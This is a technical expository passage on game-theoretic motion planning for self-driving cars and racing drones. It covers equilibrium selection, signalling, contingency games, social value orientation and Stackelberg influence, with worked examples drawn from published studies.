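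The choice of equilibrium matters little in a traffic simulator, where one program moves all the cars. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) describes a simulator in which the equilibrium also depends on the starting plans, and argues that any local equilibrium is enough to resolve each conflict. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on the road the human driver doesn't know which equilibrium the car's program has found. If the car and the human each plan for the equilibrium in which they go first, they crash, even though both plans are sensible. If each expects the other to go first, both wait.

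Engle and colleagues simulated such mismatches. They first gave the cars trajectories from different equilibria of the same scene and had them drive without replanning. In most cases the cars collided. They then let each car replan at every step from the others' latest positions, always choosing the equilibrium best for itself. Almost all the scenarios still ended in a collision, including a three-car merge and an overtaking manoeuvre into the oncoming lane. The exceptions had simple layouts, such as two cars starting far apart on a track.

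The second test is close to a worst case, because every car assumed it had priority and none learned from the others' refusal to give way. Most human drivers would brake at some point. But the test is good evidence that replanning alone does not resolve a mismatch, because both cars can recalculate from their new positions and each can again conclude that it goes first.

Engle and colleagues suggest that mismatches could explain crashes in which a driver misjudges another's path or speed. Such misjudgements contribute to at least 13 per cent of crashes in the United States and 11 per cent of fatal ones in Britain. But these figures cover misjudgements of every kind, including not noticing how fast a car is coming.

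### Conventions and focal points

People often solve this kind of problem without talking. Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they could not arrange it beforehand. According to an American Economic Association summary of later research, they chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such a solution a focal point, meaning one that stands out as the natural answer. A payoff table doesn't show why it stands out, since meeting at the station at noon has no higher payoff than meeting at any other time and place.

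Experiments support the idea of focal points most clearly when players don't care which solution they reach. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review, researchers have widely replicated Schelling's informal results for such games since 1994. Two drivers at a crossing do care, because each would rather go first. *anchoring for coordination*, a blog post on Schelling's book, describes a game closer to theirs, in which two people separately choose heads or tails. If both choose heads, one gets $3 and the other $1. If both choose tails, the amounts are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. Most pairs choose heads, even though one player would get more from tails. Later tests are less encouraging, and Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, single out conflicts of interest as the complication.

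Traffic rules work like focal points that everybody has learned. If the rule at the crossing is to give way to the right, and the human is on the right, both drivers can see that it selects the equilibrium in which the human goes first. A designer can build this in by using the rule's outcome as the first guess. Once both drivers expect the rule to hold, neither gains by breaking it, so the iteration stays at that equilibrium whichever driver updates first, as in the table of first guesses.

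A traffic light does something similar. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends an action to each player and each does best by following it. If the light gives each driver priority half the time, each gets an average payoff of 1.5, ten times the payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

Designers can also have the planner choose among equilibria by a formula. Engle and colleagues' planner finds the equilibrium with the lowest weighted sum of the drivers' costs. At a simulated crossing of two cars, the first car crossed first when its weight was at least one half, and otherwise the second car did. In the three-lane merge, lowering the merging car's weight and raising the penalty for closeness changed its behaviour in steps, each an equilibrium, from cutting in aggressively to holding back too long.

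Zhang, Han and Grammatico (2025), in *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control*, pick the equilibrium with the lowest unweighted total cost. In the earlier merging table, this rule would have the car merge ahead even though the human would prefer it to wait, because the payoffs add up to 5 if it merges ahead and 4 if it waits.

Cars that all run the same formula will agree on who goes first. A human driver knows the highway code but not the formula, so a formula that departs from the code can cause the mismatch it was meant to prevent. Local habit can matter too, since drivers in one town may routinely let one car in at the end of a ramp while those in the next may not.

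### Signalling with the car's own motion

If the rules do not settle who goes first, a driver can show what they intend. In *Modelling Implicit and Explicit Communication Between Road Users*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and Watling (2024) set out to show that game theory can describe this, which Siebinga and colleagues had doubted. Their simulated drivers are selfish. A car on the main lane moves first, by making room or closing the gap, and a second car then decides whether to join ahead of it. The joining driver does not know whether the other has noticed them or is willing to let them in.

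Bitar and colleagues ran 30,000 encounters in each of three conditions. In the first, the joining driver relied on general odds. In the second, the driver also read the other car's acceleration, and in the third, the driver also received eye contact and gestures. The joining driver misread the other's intention in about 2.7 per cent of encounters on average, either holding back when the other made room or joining when the other closed the gap. Communication cut these misreadings by 28 per cent when the drivers knew each other's preferences, such as how short a gap each would accept, and by about 10 per cent when they did not.

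Average payoffs rose for both drivers, so each had a selfish reason to take part. But when drivers did not know each other's preferences, crashes fell by 36 per cent while near misses rose by 17 per cent. Bitar and colleagues think that communication encouraged the joining driver to take more small risks. The simulation exaggerates how often drivers are distracted, and its gestures are mostly truthful by design, so it provides little evidence about bluffing.

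Plain best response gives a car no reason to signal. Zhang and colleagues add one by having the car's cost function reward moves that reveal what the other driver will do. Their car can stay in its lane, change lanes, or move to a "probing" line in between, where it shows the other driver that it intends to take the gap but can still return to its lane.

### Working out which equilibrium the human has chosen

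A car can also infer from the human's driving which equilibrium they have chosen. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, call this strategy alignment. Their test case is a robot crossing an open space with people. With two players they found two equilibria, and whoever passed first did slightly better. With three players they found eight. Six are the possible orders of passing, and in the other two all three players circle round one another, clockwise or anticlockwise.

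The equilibrium the solver finds depends on its starting point, so the robot solves the game from many random starting plans (50 with three players) to collect a set of equilibria. At every time step it updates each equilibrium and uses it to predict where everyone should be next. It then gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted the actual movement well, merges duplicates, and follows its own part of the most likely one.

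At the crossing, the human might be approaching at 10 metres per second, with the car giving the two equilibria equal odds. The car expects the human to slow by 2 metres per second every second if they mean to yield, and to hold their speed if they mean to go. Its predictions are typically off by 1 metre per second. In the first second the human slows by 1.5 metres per second, which is $e^{(1.5^2 - 0.5^2)/2} \approx 2.7$ times as likely if they mean to yield as if they mean to go. The car's estimate of the chance that they are yielding rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If they slow by the same amount in the next second, it rises to 88 per cent.

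Peters and colleagues compared a robot that inferred which equilibrium the other players were following with one that picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it, in 100 simulations with three players and another 100 with five. Inferring the equilibrium lowered costs for the robot and for the other players, who no longer had to work around a robot following a different one. With three players, the calculation ran in close to real time after the first step. With five, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, which is far too slow for traffic.

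The same game solver generated the simulated humans and the robot's predictions, so the robot's list of possible behaviours was close to complete. Peters and colleagues did not test the method with people, who may hesitate or change their minds halfway. They also assume that the humans settle on an equilibrium among themselves and the robot adapts to it. At a crossing with one human driver, this lets the human decide every time, and a driver who learned this could always go first.

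Acting on the most likely equilibrium can also be rash when a mistake could have serious consequences. After one second at the crossing, there is a 73 per cent chance that the human will yield, so a car following this rule would go. But there is a 27 per cent chance that the human will go too, and in the intersection game the car's average payoff would be −1.2 for going and 0.27 for waiting. The chance that the human goes falls below the 15.4 per cent threshold only after two seconds, when it is 12 per cent.

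### Keeping both outcomes open

The car can put off its choice during those two seconds. Suppose it is 40 metres from the crossing at 10 metres per second, and brakes comfortably at 2.5 metres per second squared. It needs 20 metres to stop, so it can hold its speed for two seconds and still have room to yield. Going first and yielding begin with the same two seconds of driving, so the car can choose between them once the human's intention is clearer. With 30 metres left, it could hold its speed for only one second, and a cautious plan would have to start by slowing down a little.

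Planners call this contingency planning. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) combined it with game theory. The car makes a separate plan for each of several versions of the human, one for each possible intention. All the plans must use the same controls until a "branching time", when the human's real intention is expected to be clear. Each version of the human responds only to the plan made for it, and the car minimises its average cost across the versions, weighted by their estimated probabilities.

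The branching time determines how cautious the car is. If the plans branch immediately, they have no shared opening, and the car has to choose one without knowing what the human intends. If they branch at the end of the planning period, a single plan must suit every intention. With a pedestrian who might walk to either side of the road, for example, the car then treats both sides as blocked and brakes hard. To estimate a time in between, the planner assumes that the human follows each predicted path in turn and counts how many steps it would need to identify that path with near certainty.

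Peters and colleagues tested this in simulations of the pedestrian scene and of overtaking a car that might change lanes, with 70 starting positions in each. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed in less than 1 per cent of runs. The contingency planner was also more efficient than one that assumed it would never learn the human's intention. It did better when the researchers gave it the true branching time, so it loses some performance by estimating that time badly. Here too the simulated humans behaved as the game predicted.

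In that work the car is unsure what the human wants, whereas at the crossing it knows this but is unsure which equilibrium the human expects. Zhang and colleagues cover this case by giving each equilibrium its own branch. They tested their planner on 100 four-second merges from recorded traffic. When the surrounding cars repeated their recorded motion, neither this planner nor a version that used the same game without the branches had any collisions. Four other planners, including one that assumed the other driver would always yield, had some. The branches widened the safety margin and made the ride smoother, but slightly slowed progress into the lane.

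One recorded driver slowed for a second, as if to let the car in, and then sped up. The planner with branches began to merge, gave up and returned to its lane with room to spare. A planner without branches detected this too late to avoid a collision. Replayed cars never react, so this test penalizes any planner that expects cooperation. When Zhang and colleagues used simulated cars that did react, collisions fell sharply, and the planners that expected cooperation did well too. Real drivers presumably fall somewhere between the two.

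Contingency plans take longer to compute as traffic gets denser. With three other drivers who might each go or yield, there are eight combinations to plan for. Solving time in the 2023 method grows roughly with the cube of the problem's size, so doubling the number of combinations multiplies the time by about eight. The drivers' intentions also become clear at different times, so *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) uses a plan that splits once for each driver and keeps the car's controls the same across any outcomes the car cannot yet tell apart.

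That method treats the branching times as fixed within each calculation, so the planner has no reason to creep forward to find out sooner whether the human will yield.

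## Adding the other driver's payoff to the plan

Plain iterative best response gives the car no reason to influence what the human does. Designers have addressed this by changing the objective used in each update. In racing, they subtract the rival's progress, so the car gains by holding the rival back. In traffic, they usually add the other driver's payoff, multiplied by a weight that can make a simulated driver considerate or spiteful.

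### Subtracting the rival's progress

Spica and colleagues developed the racing version for two drones on a closed track. Drone $i$'s plan is $\theta_i$, and $s_i(\theta_i)$ is how far along the track that plan takes it. Each drone maximizes its lead over the other at the end of the planning period, which for drone $i$ is $s_i(\theta_i) - s_j(\theta_j)$. The drones must also stay a minimum distance apart, so their plans must satisfy $\gamma(\theta_i, \theta_j) \le 0$.

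When the loop solves for drone $i$, it holds $\theta_j$ fixed, so $s_j$ is a constant and drops out. But drone $i$ does affect how far its rival gets, because the rival can't fly through it. Spica and colleagues therefore write $s_j^*(\theta_i)$ for the furthest the rival can get given drone $i$'s plan, and change the objective to

$$s_i(\theta_i) - \alpha\, s_j^*(\theta_i), \qquad \alpha \ge 0.$$

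A larger $\alpha$ makes the drone more aggressive. No simple formula exists for $s_j^*$, but its slope follows from the rival's last solution. Suppose the rival chooses a single number $x$, and the rule $\gamma(x, c) = 0$ depends on drone $i$'s plan $c$. At the rival's best choice,

$$\frac{ds_j}{dx} = \mu_j \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial x}.$$

The number $\mu_j$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much further the rival would get if the rule were one unit looser. If $c$ changes, $x$ must change too so that $\gamma$ stays at zero, which means

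$$\frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dc} + \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial c} = 0.$$

Putting the two together gives

$$\frac{ds_j^*}{dc} = \frac{ds_j}{dx}\frac{dx}{dc} = \mu_j \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{dc} = -\mu_j \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial c}.$$

With this slope, drone $i$'s problem in each update becomes

$$\max_{\theta_i}\; s_i(\theta_i) + \alpha\,\mu_j \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial \theta_i}\,\theta_i.$$

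Spica and colleagues call the method sensitivity-enhanced iterative best response. When the minimum distance doesn't restrict the rival, $\mu_j$ is zero and the problem is the same as before. When it does, the extra term rewards drone $i$ for every metre it moves towards the rival's planned position.

For example, suppose the rival is behind and to the left, so that a metre towards it means 0.6 metres back and 0.8 metres left. If $\alpha\mu_j$ is 0.5 at the last step of the plan, the best direction, written as (forward, left), is $(1, 0) + 0.5 \times (-0.6, 0.8) = (0.7, 0.4)$. The drone flies about 30 degrees left of straight ahead, across the rival's path. If $\alpha\mu_j$ were 2, it would fly almost directly left and slightly backwards. Either way, the drone's own minimum-distance rule limits how close it can get to the rival.

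### Drone and car races

In 2018, Spica and colleagues ran 900 simulated races from 150 sets of starting positions. The faster drone, with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second, always started behind the slower one, which could reach 0.5. The game planner raced against a standard planner that expected its rival to fly straight along the track at top speed, and overtook it in about 30 per cent of races when it had the faster drone. With the slower drone, the game planner kept its lead in the great majority of races, about 80 per cent according to the 2020 journal version. A purely reactive collision-avoidance method lost every race, mainly because it didn't plan ahead for bends.

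These results do not separate the effect of the extra term from the effect of the game model. For the 2020 version, Spica and colleagues also raced the planner against plain iterative best response, on a three-dimensional course at up to 2 metres per second. The faster drone won more than 70 per cent of races when it had the extra term, and about 40 per cent when its slower rival had it instead. They did not race two plain planners against each other, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from attack and how much from defence.

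They also raced real drones on an oval course about 10 metres long, where the drones located each other with onboard cameras. The drone using the game planner overtook the one using the standard planner in half of the laps it started behind, and the drone using the standard planner never overtook it. When both drones used the game planner, one passed the other once in 19 runs.

The planner assumed its opponent was using the same planner. When overtaking, it therefore predicted that the other drone would block, and steered its own drone farther sideways than necessary. Spica and colleagues suggested learning the opponent's strategy or cost function during the race.

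*Game Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Competitive Scenarios* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to cars, which can't slide sideways as a drone can. Its planner limits the curvature and acceleration of each path. It beat a standard planner in simulation, in races between two scale-model cars, and in tests of a full-size car against a simulated one. The cars blocked, feinted and overtook when they had an opening. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Self-Driving Cars in Multivehicle Competitive Scenarios* (2021), by the same researchers, covers races with more vehicles.

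Racing researchers still write competition into the objective. Li and colleagues added a "game-aware" cost to their 2026 planner, SGTP, to favour competitive moves. *Strategizing at Speed* (Papuc, Peters and colleagues, 2026) includes photography of a real drone with a game-theoretic planner overtaking another drone through a gate. The overtaken drone treated its opponent as an obstacle moving at constant velocity. The main objection to game-theoretic planning is the amount of computing it needs. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes severe scalability problems in planners that compute best responses during the race.

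### Is a blocking plan an equilibrium?

Spica and colleagues' theorem, that a converged loop meets the necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium, refers to the original race, without the extra term. Leaving aside each drone's own speed and track limits, those conditions include

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta_i} - \mu_i^* \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial \theta_i} = 0, \qquad \mu_i^* \ge 0.$$

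When the modified loop has converged, each drone's plan satisfies

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial \theta_i} + \alpha\mu_j \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial \theta_i} - \mu_i \frac{\partial \gamma}{\partial \theta_i} = 0.$$

Both drones obey the same distance rule, so the last two terms combine, and the equations match if $\mu_i^* = \mu_i - \alpha\mu_j$. But $\mu_i^*$ can't be negative, so $\mu_i \ge \alpha\mu_j$ must hold for each drone. The theorem doesn't list this condition, but Spica and colleagues write in the proof that a small enough $\alpha$ will enforce it.

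That remedy fails when $\mu_i$ is zero and $\mu_j$ is not, which is common for a drone in front, because a rival behind it doesn't hold it back. In the example above, if the front drone's own multiplier is zero, the combined multiplier is −0.5. The drone then flies 30 degrees off the direction of the track and loses 13 per cent of its forward progress. It would do better to fly straight if the rival's plan stayed fixed, so the plans are not a Nash equilibrium.

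A negative value does not always rule out an equilibrium. If the rival is directly behind and $\alpha$ is small, the front drone still flies straight ahead at full speed, which is the best it can do. But a drone that gives up progress to block is never at a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because with the rival's plan fixed, its payoff depends only on its own progress. The theorem can therefore cover blocking only when the drone loses no progress by it, for example when two lines round a bend are equally fast.

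This hardly matters in a race, since blocking may win. A designer of road cars who uses the equilibrium to predict what people will do would need to check the sign.

### Social value orientation

On the road, people often slow down to let others in. Psychologists describe how much weight a person gives to someone else's payoff by an angle called social value orientation (SVO). Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used it to model drivers. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are two drivers' rewards, the first driver maximises

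$$g_1 = \cos(\varphi_1)\, r_1 + \sin(\varphi_1)\, r_2.$$

A driver at 0 degrees is egoistic and considers only their own reward. A driver at 45 degrees is prosocial and weights both rewards equally, while one at 90 degrees is altruistic and considers only the other driver's reward. A driver at −45 degrees is competitive and tries to do better than the other driver. In laboratory studies that Schwarting and colleagues cite, about half of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent are individualistic.

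In the two-car gap example, the drivers start two seconds short of the gap they want, and each can add to it by changing speed. At 45 degrees, each minimises the sum of the two costs:

$$J_A + J_H = x_A^2 + x_H^2 + 2(2 - x_A - x_H)^2.$$

Each driver now counts the missing part of the gap twice, so their best response is to make up two thirds of what the other leaves, whereas an egoistic driver makes up half. The loop settles with each driver contributing 0.8 seconds. The table also shows the results for other angles, with each driver's own cost in the last two columns.

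| Angles | Car gains | Human eases off | Gap | Car's cost | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both −45° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both 0° | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Both 45° | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Car 45°, human 0° | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Two prosocial drivers each have a loss of 0.80, compared with 0.889 for two egoists, and they get a wider gap. Two competitive drivers do nothing, because a short gap hurts both equally and gives neither an advantage. When only the car is prosocial, the human gets most of the benefit and the car's loss is larger than with two egoists.

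### Estimating the angle from motion

A driver cannot tell the car their angle, so Schwarting and colleagues estimate it. The planner predicts the driver's path for a range of candidate angles and compares each prediction with the path the driver takes. An angle is more likely if its prediction matches more closely. Their second method scores each angle by how close to optimal the observed path would be for a driver with that angle.

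In the gap example, if the car gains 0.67 seconds, an egoistic human eases off by 0.67 seconds and a prosocial one by 0.89. Suppose the human eases off by 0.85 seconds, and predictions are typically wrong by 0.1 seconds. If the errors follow a bell curve, this response is about five times as likely from a prosocial driver as from an egoistic one.

Schwarting and colleagues describe iterative best response as levels of tacit negotiation, but they don't run it because it may take too many steps. Instead, they combine the first-order conditions of all the drivers' problems into one optimisation problem and solve that.

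Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic from the NGSIM recordings of an American motorway. The baseline assumed that each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. Modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers gave a squared position error 5 per cent below the baseline. The error was 18 per cent below the baseline when each driver had the single angle that best fitted the whole merge. Updating the angle during the merge put the error 25 per cent below the baseline and about a fifth below the egoistic game. The researchers also learned the drivers' reward functions from NGSIM data, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other roads.

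In one merge, the driver behind the gap seemed egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five seconds while dropping back, and egoistic again once the other car had merged. A person's character is unlikely to change that fast, so the angle in this case mostly describes whether the driver is making room at that moment. It helps predict the next second or two but is less useful for predicting the next encounter.

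Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others, a statistically significant difference. They may be more competitive by choice, but a driver whose lane is about to end also has good reason to accept a shorter gap, which could raise the model's estimate of competitiveness.

Another difficulty is that the estimate of the angle becomes accurate at about the time the car has to act on it. In a simulated merge with an altruistic driver at 80 degrees, the estimate was vague while the cars were far apart, became accurate once they began to affect each other, and then drifted away from the true value again.

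### When considerate drivers ignore each other

Adding the other driver's payoff doesn't always change the plan. Buckman, Schwarting and colleagues, in *Semi-Cooperative Control for Autonomous Emergency Vehicles*, prove that SVO has no effect on plain iterative best response if only a hard no-collision rule connects two drivers. While one driver chooses a plan, the other's plan is fixed, so the other's reward is a constant and its weight doesn't affect which plan is best.

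In the earlier example, two drivers both want to reach the merge point in six seconds but must arrive two seconds apart. The car claims six, and the human has to take eight. Each driver's cost grows with the square of the miss, so arriving at five and seven would halve the total. But even a prosocial car stays at six, because it treats the human's eight as fixed and its plan shows no benefit from moving.

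Buckman and colleagues solve this with "shared control". In the early rounds, each driver also plans for a few vehicles behind, as if able to steer them, but keeps only their own plan. In the example, a prosocial car would choose five for itself and seven for the human, and keep the five. In later rounds, each driver controls only their own vehicle. The human's best response to five is seven, and the car can't arrive any later without breaking the rule, so the plans stay at five and seven.

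The sensitivity term from racing would also work here with its sign reversed. When the human plans to arrive at eight seconds, moving the car's arrival earlier lowers the human's cost at a rate of 4 per second, so a prosocial car moves to the earliest time allowed, five. The human then plans to arrive at seven and the rate falls to 2, but the car's best time is still five. Reversing the sign also removes the difficulty with the proof, because the combined multiplier becomes a sum of two nonnegative numbers.

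Buckman and colleagues tested shared control with a simulated ambulance in traffic. Each simulated human could be considerate towards the ambulance and egoistic towards everyone else. The ambulance was egoistic and updated first. Its steering settled after two rounds of best response, and the other drivers' after three.

In dense two-lane traffic, the ambulance covered an average of 473 metres in 38 seconds among egoistic drivers and 506 metres among prosocial ones, a gain of 7 per cent. Buckman and colleagues report 8 per cent, which matches the gain in median distance. The median was the same for drivers with angles of 30, 45 and 90 degrees, probably because the ambulance had a clear road in most of those runs and more considerate drivers couldn't help it go further. Among egoistic drivers, it sometimes got stuck behind two cars side by side. In light traffic, the drivers' angles made no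 difference.

### Who gains from consideration

Small favours help an ambulance a lot, but ordinary traffic has no such obvious beneficiary. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (Buckman, Karaman and Rus, 2023) found little overall effect there. The study simulated 24 vehicles with different preferred speeds, all planning with shared control, and varied the share of prosocial drivers from none to all. Average speed did not improve significantly. As the share of prosocial drivers grew, their own speeds barely changed, while egoistic drivers went faster, much as the egoistic human gains in the last row of the SVO table. At twice the traffic density, prosocial driving slowed traffic down, possibly because drivers had no room to use the favours.

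In these simulations, every driver plans with the same method and knows everyone's angle. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) recruited 21 people for *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* and kept the 19 with a valid driving licence. Each drove a simulated car with a keyboard, seeing the road from above, and had to swap lanes with an automated car before the road ended after 100 or 200 metres. The participants did not know that software controlled the other car.

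The automated car searched over both cars' actions for the joint plan with the highest value of

$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1 - \alpha) R_H,$$

where $R_R$ is its own reward and $R_H$ the human's. This $\alpha$ is a selfishness factor and has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ in the racing term. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to an SVO of 45 degrees, and 0.6 to about 34 degrees. The planner does not iterate best responses, because it chooses both plans at once. The table shows how often each driver failed to reach their lane.

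| Selfishness factor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human failed | 15.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 4.3% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| Car failed | 52.2% | 10.3% | 7.5% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Both did best at 0.6. People also merged significantly faster at 0.6 than with a fully selfish car, and the car merged at least as quickly. But there were only about 54 trials per setting, 325 in total, so the car's failure rates at 0.6 and 1 differ by two or three trials.

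The car with a factor of zero failed in more than half of its trials. It optimized only the human's reward, so once the human had changed lanes, every lane was equally good for the car and it steered back and forth. Participants rated it the least considerate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver also seems rational.

The selfishness factor also changes what the planner assumes about the human. When it is 1, the car is selfish and wrongly expects the human to plan for the car's goal too. Bansal and colleagues think this mistaken expectation explains why the selfish car did worse even by its own measure. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of being fair from the benefit of predicting people better. SVO models can, because they give each driver a separate angle.

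### When the inferred cost is wrong

A few seconds of motion are weak evidence of what a driver wants, and different motives can produce the same motion. In the gap example, a prosocial human minimises $x_H^2 + 2(2 - x_A - x_H)^2$, plus a part that depends only on the car. An egoistic human who minds short gaps twice as much minimises the same expression, so the two always respond the same way. Likewise, the earlier driver who minds slowing down three times as much as the designers assumed looks like someone with an angle of −34 degrees.

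Confusing a prosocial driver with one who merely dislikes short gaps does not harm the prediction of this merge, but it matters when the car uses the estimate in a different situation. If the gap is already safe and help would only let the car avoid braking hard, the prosocial driver will help and the other will not.

Overestimating the human's angle is also more serious than underestimating it. Suppose an egoistic car believes that the human is prosocial. It plans to gain only 0.5 seconds and expects the human to ease off by 1 second. If the human is really at −34 degrees, they ease off by only 0.375 seconds, and the gap is 0.875 seconds instead of the 1.14 it would have been with the right estimate. If the car expects −34 degrees and the human is prosocial, the gap is a comfortable 1.62 seconds, and the car has only sped up more than it needed to. A planner should therefore lean towards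 expecting less help while the evidence is weak.

Buckman and colleagues acknowledge in their ambulance work that if the estimated angles are wrong or people don't act rationally, the drivers may be playing different games, and the method does not guarantee safety. They suggest adding costs that keep a larger safety margin.

Other researchers try to correct the estimate during the drive. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2020), in *LUCIDGames*, object that game-theoretic planners assume they know the other agents' objectives, which is rarely true in practice. Their method infers those objectives from observed motion during the game. Another approach calculates how slight changes in the assumed objectives would change the predicted equilibrium, then adjusts the objectives so that the prediction better fits the observed motion.

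Two newer designs described earlier rely less on the human's cost function. BIBeR, from 2025, updates only its confidence in its model of each driver, and the 2026 response maps of Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari need no cost function for the human. With a response map, the car doesn't have to decide whether kindness or caution explains a driver's behavior, but the map requires examples of how drivers respond to the plans the car might choose, and a single merge provides very few.

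## How the result compares with other equilibrium concepts

When iterative best response converges, it finds a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that neither driver can commit to a plan before the other chooses. Other planners keep the same cost functions but assume that one driver commits first, that people reason only a step or two ahead, or that both drivers will carry out a shared plan. Each assumption gives a different prediction of who makes room.

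The two-car gap example shows how much the predictions differ. The drivers need a two-second gap, to which the car contributes $x_A$ seconds and the human $x_H$. Each driver's cost is the square of their own contribution plus the square of the remaining shortfall.

| Assumption | Car gains | Human eases off | Gap | Car's cost | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
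| Car leads, human follows (Stackelberg) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Both drivers try to lead | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Car at level 1, human at level 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Car at level 2, human at level 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Car at level 3, human at level 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Joint optimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
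| Car follows the joint plan, human does not | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

### Committing first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one driver commits to a plan and the other responds optimally. If the car commits to gaining $x_A$ seconds, the human eases off by $1 - x_A/2$ seconds, leaving the gap $1 - x_A/2$ seconds short. The car's cost is therefore $x_A^2 + (1 - x_A/2)^2$, which is lowest at $x_A = 0.4$, the commitment in the earlier bargaining example. The car does less than its Nash share because the human adds a twentieth of a second for every tenth the car holds back.

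A planner working with whole trajectories rarely has a formula for the human's response, $x_H^*$, but it can still work out how its own cost changes with its plan:

$$\frac{dJ_A}{dx_A} = \frac{\partial J_A}{\partial x_A} + \frac{\partial J_A}{\partial x_H}\,\frac{dx_H^*}{dx_A}$$

Iterative best response leaves out the last term, because it holds the human's plan fixed. A Stackelberg planner keeps it, and finds the slope of the human's response by differentiating the condition that the human's plan is optimal:

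$$\frac{dx_H^*}{dx_A} = -\frac{\partial^2 J_H / \partial x_H \partial x_A}{\partial^2 J_H / \partial x_H^2} = -\frac{2}{4} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

At the Nash plan of 2/3, the first term of the slope of the car's cost is zero and the second is $(-4/3)(-1/2) = 2/3$. The slope is positive, so the cost falls if the car does a little less, and the planner reduces the car's share until it reaches 0.4. For real trajectories, the second derivatives become large matrices, and the planner has to solve the human's problem again for every plan it considers.

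Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, used this kind of calculation to influence human drivers. They used inverse reinforcement learning to find the objective that best explained a person's recorded driving, then gave the car an objective that depended on what the human did. The car used signals that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of the human to slow them down, blocked two lanes at once to move them into another lane, and backed up slightly to get them to cross a junction first.

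Ten licensed drivers then encountered the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove significantly slower when the car planned to slow them, moved over when it blocked their lanes, and crossed the junction first more often when it backed up. Their speeds did not exactly match the model's prediction. The study shows that a car can influence people over a short encounter, even with an imperfect model of them.

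The calculation assumes that the human knows the car's plan and treats it as fixed. That is reasonable for the next half-second, which a driver can judge from the car's motion, but not for the next five seconds. The car also has to stick to its plan, even though it would gain by changing it once the human has eased off. Receding-horizon planning makes this harder because the car reconsiders its plan several times a second.

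If both drivers believe they are leading, each contributes 0.4 seconds and expects 0.8 from the other. The gap is then only 0.8 seconds, and each driver's cost is 80 per cent higher than at the Nash equilibrium. If each driver instead believes the other is leading, each expects 0.4 seconds and contributes 0.8, which is the joint optimum in this example.

Leading becomes trivial when only a hard no-collision rule connects the drivers. *ALGAMES* explains that the leader can then ignore the rule and leave the follower to satisfy it. In the earlier example, two drivers both want to arrive after six seconds but must be two seconds apart. The leader takes the six-second slot, as the driver who updates first can in iterative best response.

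People may also stop following the car's lead once they know how it behaves. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), 63 online participants each met a simulated Stackelberg car 36 times on a motorway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The car's objective rewarded avoiding collisions and limiting the human's progress. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports that the car influenced people at first, but the effect did not last. Online participants learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres, and 12 people who drove in person learned to anticipate and avoid them. The effect may fade more slowly in ordinary traffic, because drivers have more reason to resist a car that obstructs them than one that is only trying to merge. But commuters who met the same model of car every day would have many chances to learn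 its behaviour.

### Leading one step at a time

Fisac and colleagues use a feedback Stackelberg game, in which the car, as leader, reveals only its current action rather than its whole plan. The car picks an action for the next half-second, the human sees it and replies, and the next step starts from the resulting state. The human's replies are noisy, as in quantal response models, so any action is possible but better ones are more likely.

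The planner solves this game by dynamic programming. It starts at the last step and works out the car's best action in every possible situation, then repeats this one step earlier at a time until it reaches the present, each time using the values it has just computed. To keep the number of situations manageable, Fisac and colleagues describe each one by three quantities: the distance between the cars along the road, the automated car's position across the road, and the difference in speed. Even so, their grid has 101 × 17 × 43 points, or about 74,000.

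The computer solves the game in advance over a five-second horizon and stores the results in a table. On the road, a second planner with a realistic model of the vehicle plans the next half-second and uses the table to evaluate the situation at the end of it. This planner uses iterative best response and leaves out the influence term.

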